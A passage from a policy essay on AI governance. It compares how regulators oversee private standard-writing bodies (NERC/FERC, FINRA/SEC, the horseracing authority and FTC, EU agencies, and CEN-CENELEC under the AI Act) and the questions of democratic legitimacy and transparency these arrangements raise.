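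With AI, the worry is that a state will refuse a standard because it wants a laxer rule for its own laboratories. The EU's long refusal to accept the Codex standards on beef hormones is a misleading precedent, because the EU wanted a stricter rule. Its refusal cost foreign exporters money but put no foreign consumer in more danger. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on older regimes as models for AI, gives the example of a system developed in one country and misused by someone in a second, which harms people in a third. Microsoft sells AI worldwide and would benefit from uniform rules, but the example is sound. The third country cannot protect itself by refusing to buy the model.

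Trade penalties would not help much. The arbitrators in the hormone case set the American duties by estimating lost exports. If attackers use a foreign AI model against a country's hospitals, that country has lost no exports, so the same formula could produce a penalty of zero.

Excluding a model from the market works best when a company runs it on its own servers and sells access. A government can fine that company, block its payments or order local customers to stop using the model, and Australia's planned law would rely on this kind of pressure. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. Such a model crosses borders as a file, with no port or airport where an inspector could stop it. A ban can still stop large businesses from using it, but probably not criminals.

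Exclusion also hurts the country that imposes it. The harm was small when the FAA stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes, because American passengers could fly with other airlines. But a country that excluded one of the few leading AI models might put its own firms at a disadvantage, and the developer's government would know this. The leading states can also withhold their models from others, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access. They could press smaller countries into accepting a standard, much as the United States pressed Taiwan, while nobody had similar leverage over them. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed would try to create such leverage by having certified states act together on trade.

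Weighted objections would be hard to design for an AI treaty while the United States and China lead the field. Suppose a treaty copied the SOLAS rule but weighted objections by computing power instead of tonnage, and suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 60% of that power, China 20% and everyone else 20%. If states with half the computing power could block an amendment, the United States could do so alone, but China would need a third of the members to object with it. Lowering the threshold to 20% would give China a veto, but would also let the other states block amendments by objecting together. Reserved seats without vetoes would avoid this problem, but neither leading state has shown much sign of accepting a system in which it could be outvoted.

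Because there are so few leading AI developers, a standard that bound the United States and China would cover most frontier development, whatever other states did. The International Maritime Organization, by contrast, needed a rule that worked even when dozens of governments were inattentive. Letting states without frontier developers opt out of an AI standard would do little harm, provided that they did not become havens for companies trying to escape the rules. The standard would achieve almost nothing, however, if the United States and China opted out.

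Inspection is the other missing condition. A port officer can compare a ship with its certificate in public view, but testing an unreleased model means handling one of its developer's most valuable secrets. An AI body could partly avoid this problem by vetting national regulators and leaving the models to them. IMO has had a similar power since 1997, when it became able to vet how governments train, examine and certify seafarers, using information the governments supply. But the AI body would then depend on evidence from the government with the most to gain from leniency.

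Signatures on a treaty would be weak evidence that an AI regime could hold, because states readily sign up to standards their companies already meet. Stronger evidence would be the United States or China changing its rules for its own developers after losing a vote, or allowing an amendment that delayed one of its own companies' releases to take effect by not objecting. Another useful test would come if a mid-sized market excluded a leading model for failing a standard. If the government kept the model out for a year despite complaints from local firms, and the developer then fixed it, market access would have worked for AI roughly as it does for aviation. If people in that country went on using copies, or the government gave in after a few weeks, the exclusion would have failed.

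Governments could start by adapting Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to report where their aviation rules differ from international standards. They could agree on a list of basic tests for frontier models and publish each point on which their own rules differ, without needing a vote or inspectors. A state that declined to report would at least make its position visible, and independent evaluators could check some of the other reports by testing models already on sale.

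## Accept, reject or amend: how overseers check a standard-writer

States can often ignore an international standard they dislike. A regulator can't as easily ignore a draft it dislikes from its own technical body, because companies need a rule to follow and the regulator may have no legal power to write one. Some regulators can only return the draft, while others can rewrite it, or write their own if the technical body fails to deliver. Three American procedures and two European ones cover most of these possibilities.

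### Electricity: return the draft or order a new one

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which provided for mandatory standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit body, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether they take effect.

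Under section 215 (U.S. Code, 2014), FERC must return any standard it disapproves, even in part, for NERC to reconsider. FERC may also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, but it may not write the text. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition, which FERC must judge for itself.

Because FERC can order a proposal, NERC can't block change by proposing nothing. In July 2016 FERC ordered a standard on cyber risks in the equipment and software that utilities buy, and gave NERC a year to submit it, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. But an order doesn't determine the text. Suppose the technical body in the seven-state example wants a strictness of 10, and its overseer orders it to tighten a status quo of 24. The body could submit 25. The overseer can return the draft as often as it likes, but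 the standard stays at 24 in the meantime.

FERC found a partial way round this in Order 693, its 2007 decision on NERC's first set of compulsory standards. It approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted, but told NERC to change 56 of the 83. This let FERC enforce those 56 while NERC revised them. If FERC had returned them instead, the country would have had no enforceable rule on those subjects until the revisions were done. Where FERC suggested a specific fix, it let NERC offer a different one that would meet the same concern equally well.

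*When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2023) describes how FERC found that NERC had failed to carry out some of its directives and had been too slow with others. Part of the problem was that the industry votes on NERC's drafts, so utilities could vote down a standard that FERC had ordered. In March 2010 FERC told NERC to remove this conflict from its rules, and in September it refused to reconsider (*Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration*, 2010). NERC later adopted a special rule that lets its board step in when a ballot fails to produce a standard FERC has ordered. An AI body whose members vote on drafts would need a similar rule.

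Repeated revision can also take years. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for winter. No compulsory standard for winter preparation was in force when a worse freeze struck in February 2021 and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. FERC could have ordered NERC to propose one at any time in between, so the power to order proposals helps only if the overseer uses it.

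In February 2023 FERC approved a new cold-weather standard but ordered changes, partly because plant owners could excuse themselves by declaring technical, commercial or operational constraints. It approved a second version in June 2024, with more changes due within nine months, and a third in September 2025, more than four and a half years after the blackouts. If FERC had been able to amend the standard itself, it could have deleted the excuse in 2023. But it would have had to know which plants really could not protect their equipment, and the owners know that best.

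### Securities and horseracing: the overseer may rewrite

The SEC, the American securities regulator, has more power over the industry-funded FINRA than FERC has over NERC. FINRA proposes rules, and the SEC approves those that are consistent with securities law. The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules when it thinks this necessary or appropriate. It has the same power over stock exchanges.

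The SEC used this power in 1988 to stop exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), holding that Congress had not authorised the SEC to regulate how shareholders divide power within a company. In 1994 the main exchanges adopted much the same rule after the SEC urged them to. The SEC thus obtained by persuasion a rule it could not impose, although the New York Stock Exchange had long chosen to require equal voting rights and may have needed little persuading.

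Lawsuits over horseracing regulation tested whether an overseer needs the power to amend a standard-writer's rules. In 2020 Congress recognised a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, and told it to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four of its nine governors come from the racing industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mainly deals with consumer protection and competition, had 60 days to act on each proposed rule and had to approve it if it was consistent with the law and with rules the FTC had already approved.

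The FTC therefore lacked full power to accept or reject rules. It could refuse a rule that broke the law, but not one it thought unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's views. It still had some influence over drafts. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) notes that in March 2022 the FTC directed the Authority to modify parts of its enforcement rule that did not fit the FTC's reading of the statute.

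In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the arrangement unconstitutional. It applied the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may use government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. Congress amended the law by the end of that year, copying the wording of the SEC's power almost exactly. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, including when it disagrees with the policy behind them.

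Horse owners and trainers argued that the Authority was still in charge because it wrote the first draft. The Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) rejected this. The judges wrote that the problem "was never that the private entity proposed the rules" but that the FTC could not second-guess them. They added that the amendment also strengthens the approval stage, because the FTC only has to approve proposals that are consistent with its own rules, which it can now change.

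FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's guide to the litigation, reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended law have accepted how the Authority writes rules but disagree about how it enforces them.

| Date | Court | Writing rules | Enforcing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Unconstitutional | Not decided |
| 2023, after the amendment | Sixth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful |
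| 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful | Unconstitutional |
| 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Sent the cases back to be reconsidered | Sent the cases back to be reconsidered |
| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful | Unconstitutional |

The Supreme Court sent the cases back because it had just upheld another scheme in which a private company helps a federal agency, in that case to run a subsidy programme. The Fifth Circuit thought the new ruling changed nothing, but it has suspended the effect of its 2026 decision. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July. In August the government and the Authority asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision.

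The dispute over enforcement matters for any AI body that would run tests as well as write them. The Authority, a private body, can investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC first. By June 2026 its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the Fifth Circuit thought this was too late, because the search and the fine have already happened and the penalty may apply during the appeal.

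The Justice Department responds with the example of the rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches a video of the race and decides whether a jockey broke the rule, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide again. The department argues that the Authority has only made a recommendation in such a case. It also points out that the FTC controls the rules for investigations and hearings.

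AI testing could resemble either example. If the evidence is a stored record of a model's answers, an agency could check it as easily as the video. But if a private body holds back a release while the agency reviews the test, the developer may lose weeks of sales that no appeal can restore. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a law that let Hassabis's proposed body block releases would probably need to give a federal agency control before each block took effect, while under the Sixth Circuit's, a full review afterwards might be enough.

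### EU financial rules: send the draft back, then amend

The EU has three financial agencies, for banking, for securities markets, and for insurance and pensions. They draft detailed technical standards, and the Commission makes them binding. Under the 2010 regulations that created the agencies, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The agency drafts a standard, normally consults the public, and sends the text to the Commission.
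2. The Commission decides whether to adopt it, normally within three months.
3. If the Commission wants to refuse or change the text, it returns it with reasons. The agency then has six weeks to revise it.
4. If the agency sends nothing, or its new draft does not contain the changes that the Commission wanted, the Commission may adopt the standard with its own changes or reject it.
5. If the agency misses its original deadline, the Commission can set another. If the agency misses that too, the Commission may write the standard itself.

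The Commission must consult the agency before changing a draft. According to the regulations' preamble, it should change drafts only in rare cases, because the agencies know the daily working of financial markets best.

In 2024, for example, the three agencies drafted a standard on when banks, insurers and other financial firms may let their technology suppliers subcontract important services. In January 2025 the Commission rejected the draft, saying that one article went further than the law allowed. In March the agencies accepted the Commission's reading, and the Commission adopted the standard without that article. The agencies had a chance to explain how removing the article would affect the rest of the text, and the rejection delayed the standard by about two months.

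### Harmonised standards and the Commission's fallback

The European Commission can withhold legal recognition from the harmonised standards that support the AI Act, but it cannot amend them. The European standards bodies write every version. Independent consultants usually assess whether a finished standard meets the legal requirements, but the Commission has said that it will assess the AI standards itself.

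Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", when a harmonised standard is missing. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, just as if it had followed a harmonised standard. Otherwise, it must show that its own solution is at least as good.

The Commission can write its own specification only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from what it asked for or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no recognised harmonised standard on the subject and no prospect of one within a reasonable time. The Commission must consult an advisory forum of industry, civil society and academics, and a committee of member-state representatives examines the text. Once the Commission recognises a harmonised standard on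 the same subject, it must repeal its specification.

The fallback covers duties for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. But the Commission's requests for AI standards don't cover the cyberattack test in the running example, so it could write a common specification for that test only after it had asked the standards bodies for a standard and they had failed.

### How the Commission steers AI standards informally

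The Commission also influences standards in ways not listed among its legal powers. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, published in June 2026, studied how it does this with the European bodies CEN-CENELEC and ETSI (the telecommunications standards institute) and with the international bodies ISO and IEC. They examined more than 50 official documents and ten years of annual reports, and interviewed ten policymakers, standard-setters and civil society representatives off the record between October 2024 and March 2025. They chose interviewees largely by availability, and they acknowledge that others can't easily check the findings.

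The Commission's methods can be sorted by its relationship with each body. EU law gives the European bodies their special role and could also take it away. ISO and IEC would carry on much as before without EU recognition, although they would lose some prestige, so the Commission has to persuade them. One official said that people win arguments in standard-setting only through knowledge of the substance, not through political pressure. Ideas can also spread through persuasion. An EU expert group promoted the term "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and ISO later used it in its own work.

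Formally, the Commission may not interfere with the content of a standard once the European bodies have accepted its request. Much of the bargaining therefore happens earlier, while the Commission drafts the request in consultation with those bodies. The Commission has also stayed closer to the AI work than usual because the standards touch on fundamental rights. A standard on bias, for example, has to deal with how much bias is acceptable, which isn't a purely technical question.

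Hennessy and Mügge write that the Commission has, "by its own admission", taken an active part in working group discussions, but in the statement they quote, the Commission says only that officials follow the discussions and monitor the work. The stronger evidence comes from two members of the European AI committee, who told them that officials had weighed in when drafts conflicted with the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge mark this kind of involvement as "not observed" in their table of methods because they had so few sources for it. It's plausible that officials shape the text during these discussions, but the study doesn't establish how often or how much.

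The Commission's treatment of ETSI is better documented. In 2022 it complained publicly that some multinational companies had gained too many votes there, and threatened to propose changing the law if the standards bodies did not reform. It then gave ETSI only a secondary role in its request for AI standards. After an amendment to EU law required national delegates to take the key decisions, ETSI restricted participation in harmonised standards to national standards bodies. European public funding for ETSI also fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Hennessy and Mügge found no public explanation for the cut, so it may be unrelated to the dispute.

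In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC announced that a small group would finish six badly delayed AI drafts before returning them to the usual working groups. Some national standards bodies objected. Hennessy and Mügge call the step unprecedented. They say it would come close to a public takeover of private standard-setting if the Commission had pressed for it, but they don't show that the Commission did. CEN-CENELEC said only that it had consulted its "institutional partners" and the civil society groups that EU law recognises.

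They see a risk that open interference will damage the legitimacy of European standards, and they cite press reports that trust between the European and international committees has already suffered. Companies and foreign experts may stop trusting a process if they think officials have already decided the outcome. The European AI committee has more than 1,000 experts, many of whom work for companies that could put their time to other uses. If the Commission often overrode them, it could lose the expertise it relies on.

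On the other hand, the standards bodies could lose legitimacy if the Commission did too little. ISO's standard for AI management systems treats risk mainly as a risk to the organisation using AI, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European standard-setters themselves rejected the ISO definition. If they had accepted it, a company could have gained legal protection by following a standard that mainly addressed risks to the company itself.

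### The five procedures compared

| Procedure | Who proposes | Can the overseer amend? | Can it return a draft? | Can it order a proposal? | Can it write a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity | NERC | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| US securities | FINRA, or the SEC on its own initiative | Yes | It can refuse, and FINRA can try again | It can make the change itself | Yes |
| US horseracing since the 2022 amendment | The Authority, or the FTC on its own initiative | Yes | It can refuse, and the Authority can try again | It can make the change itself | Yes |
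| EU financial standards | The EU agencies | Yes, after returning the draft | Yes, for six weeks | It can set a new deadline | Yes, after a second missed deadline |
| EU harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No | It can refuse recognition and ask for a revision | It can ask, and they may refuse | Yes, through common specifications, if the conditions are met |

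None of these overseers depends entirely on what the technical body chooses to send, although the Commission nearly does when it has not requested a harmonised standard. Four of the five can write their own text in at least some circumstances, but FERC can't, so it responds to a weak draft by issuing another order.

### When an unused power changes the draft

A power to amend can affect a standard even if the overseer never uses it. Take a single overseer that wants a strictness of 40, a status quo of 24 and a technical body that wants 70. If the overseer can only accept or reject, the body gets 56, as it did when state 40 was pivotal. Now suppose the overseer may rewrite the draft, but the work, delay and risk of a lawsuit would be as bad for it as ending up 6 points from its goal. It will then accept anything up to 46, so the body proposes 46 and the overseer approves it unchanged. Counting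 amendments would miss this effect, even though the power lowered the standard by 10 points.

The threat to rewrite a standard works only if the overseer could carry it out. If rewriting were as bad for the overseer as missing its goal by 16 points or more, it would still accept 56. A court can also remove the threat, as the SEC's defeat in 1990 shows. The FTC has a different problem, because its usual work gives it little reason to employ experts on racetracks and horse medicines.

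An overseer that lacks expertise can gain very little from the right to amend. Suppose that rewriting a draft is no burden to the overseer, but its staff understand the tests poorly, and a text they aim at 40 is equally likely to produce 20, 40 or 60. They would miss by about 13 points on average, so the overseer would accept a draft as high as 53. If better staff cut the possible error from 20 points to 6, the average miss would be 4 points and the overseer would accept nothing above 44. The legal right alone moves the standard 3 points closer to what the overseer wants, and competent staff move it another 9.

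But if the overseer can amend proposals too easily, the technical body has less reason to do research. In the earlier example based on Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a body that wanted 50 did research requiring effort equivalent to 12 points only when the overseer could not amend the result.

A moderate burden on amending works better than either free amendment or none. If amending imposes a burden of 6 points on the overseer, the body can get 46 adopted. That leaves the body 4 points from its goal instead of about 17, which makes the research just worth doing. The overseer ends up 6 points from its own goal, compared with 10 when it could only accept or reject and about 13 when it could amend freely. With a burden of only 5 points, the body could get 45 adopted, but it would gain slightly less than 12 points and so would skip the research. No legislator could set the burden that precisely,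 but the example suggests why making amendment somewhat difficult may be useful.

The way overseers have used these powers gives only hints about whether they work this way. In January 2023, soon after Congress let the FTC amend the Authority's rules, the FTC confirmed its earlier approvals and explained that it could now make its own policy choices. The FTC may have agreed with the rules, or it may have lacked the time and knowledge to improve them. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* points out that the Authority's rules remain binding unless the FTC acts. Cato, a libertarian think tank, has filed a brief against the arrangement, but it is right on this point.

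A researcher could learn more by comparing the Authority's drafts from before and after the amendment. If the threat of FTC changes matters, the later drafts should be closer to what the FTC had said it wanted, even when the FTC changed nothing. The evidence would be limited, because the Authority writes few major rules and the FTC's own leadership changed in 2025. Researchers could make a similar comparison if the European Commission ever gained the right to amend harmonised standards.

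### What rewriting costs

Amendments can also break a technical text whose parts depend on each other, like the limits in the draft superintelligence treaty. For example, a standard might test a model's hacking ability by giving it ten attempts at each task, and block its release if it solves more than half of the tasks. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 89% of the tasks and be blocked. If an overseer cut the attempts from ten to one to save testing costs but left the threshold unchanged, the same model would solve about 20% of the tasks and pass, although it would be just as capable of harm.

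The technical body would quickly spot a change that made the standard incoherent, so returning the draft to it first, as the European Commission must with financial standards, removes much of that risk. The overseer's power to amend the draft later gives the body a reason to take the overseer's objections seriously. FERC describes its concern and accepts an equally good solution, which also uses the technical body's knowledge, but without a power to amend, this practice can lead to repeated revisions.

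Of the five procedures, the financial one looks like the best starting point for AI standards. The overseer would return a draft with reasons, give the technical body a few weeks to answer, and then choose between the revised text and its own. If the body proposed nothing by a second deadline, the overseer could write a temporary standard. A developer could still wait out a few weeks more easily than the years that the cold-weather rules took.

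The case for this procedure weakens if the overseer wants a laxer standard than the shared interest requires, as the states did in the earlier example with a shared optimum of 55. Governments would have to decide in advance whether they worry more about an overambitious technical body or an overseer that gives in to its own companies. If they worry more about the overseer, they could let it tighten a safety test by amendment but make it return the draft whenever it wanted a weaker test.

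## Democratic legitimacy and the law on delegated standard-making

An overseer that can rewrite a technical body's drafts gives elected governments some control over that body. Whether that control is enough depends on what makes a rule legitimate, that is, what gives people good reason to accept it even when they dislike it.

### Participation and results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people should accept a rule. Under input legitimacy, they should accept it because they had a say in it, usually by electing the people who made it. Under output legitimacy, they should accept it because it solves a shared problem that they could not solve alone. Scharpf thought the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy, because voters who lose an election accept the outcome more easily when they see the winners as members of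 the same community, and Europeans did not have a strong enough sense of being one.

An international AI body would have even less of a shared community behind it, and its results would be harder to see than a central bank's. If a safety standard prevents a catastrophe, the public sees the same thing it would have seen if no catastrophe had been coming.

Majone, who compared regulators with central banks, also judges delegation by its results. He thinks majorities should decide policies that take from some people to give to others. On policies that can make everyone better off, he thinks politicians do badly because they favour their supporters and look no further than the next election. Independent experts can do better, provided that the law gives them a narrow goal, they explain their decisions and courts can check them. He would leave most EU regulation to such experts.

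Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in a 2006 article, *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, that although courts and central banks may need protection from majority politics, most EU regulation does not resemble central banking. Firms that sell only at home lose when the EU opens their market, and producers lose from environmental rules. Even when a policy benefits everyone, the choice between versions of it decides who benefits most.

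Their other argument is that voters need an opposition. People often work out what they want from a policy by hearing rival politicians argue about it. Experts might happen to choose what voters would have chosen, but without an opposition that offers alternatives and can replace the people in charge, voters cannot tell whether they did, and have no assurance that the experts will go on choosing well. This argument is especially strong against a sole right to propose, which keeps rival texts from reaching a vote.

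### How much bias, and how much risk?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", but it gives no number. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asks how much bias a system may have and who should decide.

Suppose a bank uses AI to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, of whom 500 would default in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the system catches 80% of future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. It therefore flags 500 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who would have repaid. In group B it flags 200 people, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of those who would have repaid. A reliable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be refused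 as one from group B.

Better engineering could reduce the errors but not remove the choice. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect system cannot equalise all three percentages across groups with different default rates. A standard on bias therefore has to specify which percentage matters most, or how much inequality to tolerate in each, and any choice shifts wrongful refusals from one group to another. By Majone's own test, elected politicians should make that decision.

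His defenders reply that group A may be a minority that elected politicians have little reason to protect. This is a good argument for courts and fixed rights, but a weak one for a committee on which the banks' software suppliers have seats.

A limit on catastrophic risk looks more like a question for experts, because a catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone. People would still disagree about how much to give up to avoid one. A patient who hopes a more capable model will find a cure might accept more risk than someone who expects nothing from AI. A company's shareholders gain from an early release, while the possible victims include foreigners and children.

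A standards body can also leave decisions about acceptable outcomes to the companies that apply its standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, the European committee that drafts AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. For example, a standard might require a bank to look for bias, record what it finds and take steps to reduce it, but let the bank or its supplier decide how much bias may remain. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out that a company could meet every requirement and still cause the harm the standard was meant to prevent.

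The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to the standards bodies. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for a law listing subjects that standards may not settle, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. Such a ban would leave the bank's question open unless legislators answered it themselves, and they had the chance to do so when they wrote the Act. Hennessy and Mügge, who studied the Commission's influence on AI standards, cite earlier research suggesting that politicians may like to have sensitive issues settled away from public view.

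It would be better for the technical body to write several complete versions of a standard, estimate the consequences of each, and let elected overseers choose. For a bank's screening system, one version might equalise the chance of a wrongful refusal across groups, and another the reliability of a flag. The body would keep control of the technical detail, though it could still steer the choice by leaving a version out.

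### What the European courts have decided

American judges accepted a private rule-writer in horseracing once a federal agency could rewrite its rules. European judges have also looked for public control over delegated powers since 1958, when the Court of Justice decided *Meroni*. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, ran a scheme to keep scrap metal affordable for steelmakers. Under it, two bodies governed by Belgian private law calculated the levies that steel companies paid to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use, but not a wide discretion that would let the delegate make economic policy. It also objected that the two bodies, unlike the High Authority, did not have to give reasons or publish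 data.

Lawyers long read *Meroni* as a tight limit on EU agencies. In 2012 the EU gave its securities agency, ESMA, the power to ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply. ESMA could act only against cross-border threats to financial markets that national regulators had not dealt with. Britain argued that this still left the agency too much discretion. In January 2014 the Court upheld the power because the law set conditions for its use, made the bans temporary and let judges review them. It also noted that ESMA was a public body created by the EU's legislators, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*. The judgment loosened the limit for agencies without clearly doing the same for private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

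The Court of Justice still applies *Meroni*. In 2017 the EU's agency for failing banks decided to write off the shares of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sell it to a competitor for one euro. The Commission endorsed the plan the same day. When a shareholder sued the agency, the Court held in June 2024 that the plan had become binding only through the Commission's endorsement, so the shareholder should have sued the Commission. Citing *Meroni*, the Court said that the Commission had to take responsibility for the discretionary parts of the decision.

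A technical body with the sole right to propose standards would probably pass these tests formally, because a proposal binds nobody until the overseer adopts it. But an overseer that cannot judge a proposal may not really take responsibility for it by adopting it.

In October 2016, the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. The case arose after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Pyrite in the rock swelled and cracked the building, and the builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs. The contract dispute depended partly on an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether EU judges could interpret the European text. In ruling that they could, the Court of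 Justice relied on the Commission's role, since the Commission had requested the standard, had to monitor its drafting in detail and had published its reference. The Court added that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in deciding whether the seller had broken a private contract.

The Commission says it responded with a new template for requests, guidance on checking finished standards and closer oversight of drafting. It also lists its standardisation handbook, the Vademecum, but the version it cites dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

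EU law caps the tar and nicotine that a cigarette may emit, as measured by ISO's methods. In a 2022 case, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that ISO's machines leave the tiny holes in a filter open, whereas smokers cover them with their fingers and lips and so inhale more than the machines measure. The EU's Court of Justice held that the law could refer to ISO standards, and that these could bind tobacco companies, which can obtain them through national standards bodies. But the standards could be enforced against the general public only if the Official Journal published their text.

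Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. The EU's General Court agreed with the Commission in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that people must be able to read the law that may affect them, so there was an overriding public interest in releasing the standards.

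In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law that would turn this ruling into a general rule. Standards developed under EU law would be available in free online repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. This would cover about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards, according to the Romanian outlet Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law.

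People who can read the finished standard learn what the rule is, but not who argued for it or which alternatives the committee rejected. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, agendas and minutes fall outside the 2024 ruling. It adds that it would have to refuse requests for such papers, because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Official Journal has now cited the first AI Act standard, on quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), but the record of how the committee wrote it remains closed.

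### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC cite more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries (*CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 highlights Europe's role in AI standardization at WAIC 2025*), but most of them do not sit on the European committee, JTC 21. Hallensleben (2025), in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, counted about 200 experts working directly in JTC 21 and more than 1,000 on the national committees that follow its work and advise each country's standards body.

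Corporate Europe Observatory searched social media and public documents for people who said they took part in JTC 21. It found 143 and classified most of them.

| Background | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, so it can place people in several delegations. One anonymous expert described seeing seven people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, and later realising that they all had the same manager. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them.

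The sample has a weakness, because people who advertise their committee work online may differ from those who do not, and consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that most experts still came from industry.

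Both figures could be roughly right if many consultants called themselves independent. Outsiders can't check this, because the questionnaire's results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. The membership list there gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer. The Commission defends a large role for industry in any case, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

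Headcounts also miss much of how influence works. Shrishak explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. CEN and CENELEC wanted a small group of already-active experts for the six delayed drafts, which favours organisations that can afford to participate all the time.

The law recognises four European organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, and all four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. But only national standards bodies vote on the final text. At a seminar (slides in CEN and CENELEC, 2026), the ETUC called its right to give an opinion "nice to have" but with "limited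 teeth". It can try to influence the 34 national members, but it does not have 34 experts to send to them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and make the committee more balanced. It modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy.

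The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that make AI systems. This is a fair objection to adopting all of the rules, but requiring members to publish their affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission also said that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations responsible for their own internal rules, and that anyone interested can read the papers by joining through a national body.

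In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In the same letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

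The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission in her decision of 25 November (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), although the headlines on 27 November, when she announced the result, could give the impression that the Commission had lost. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to bring in more civil society groups. She also encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and attached suggestions.

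The decision does not resolve the deeper complaint that the AI Act should not have handed questions about fundamental rights to the standards system. That choice was for legislators to make, and an Ombudsman judges only whether the Commission runs the system properly.

### Which remedies would keep a sole proposer useful?

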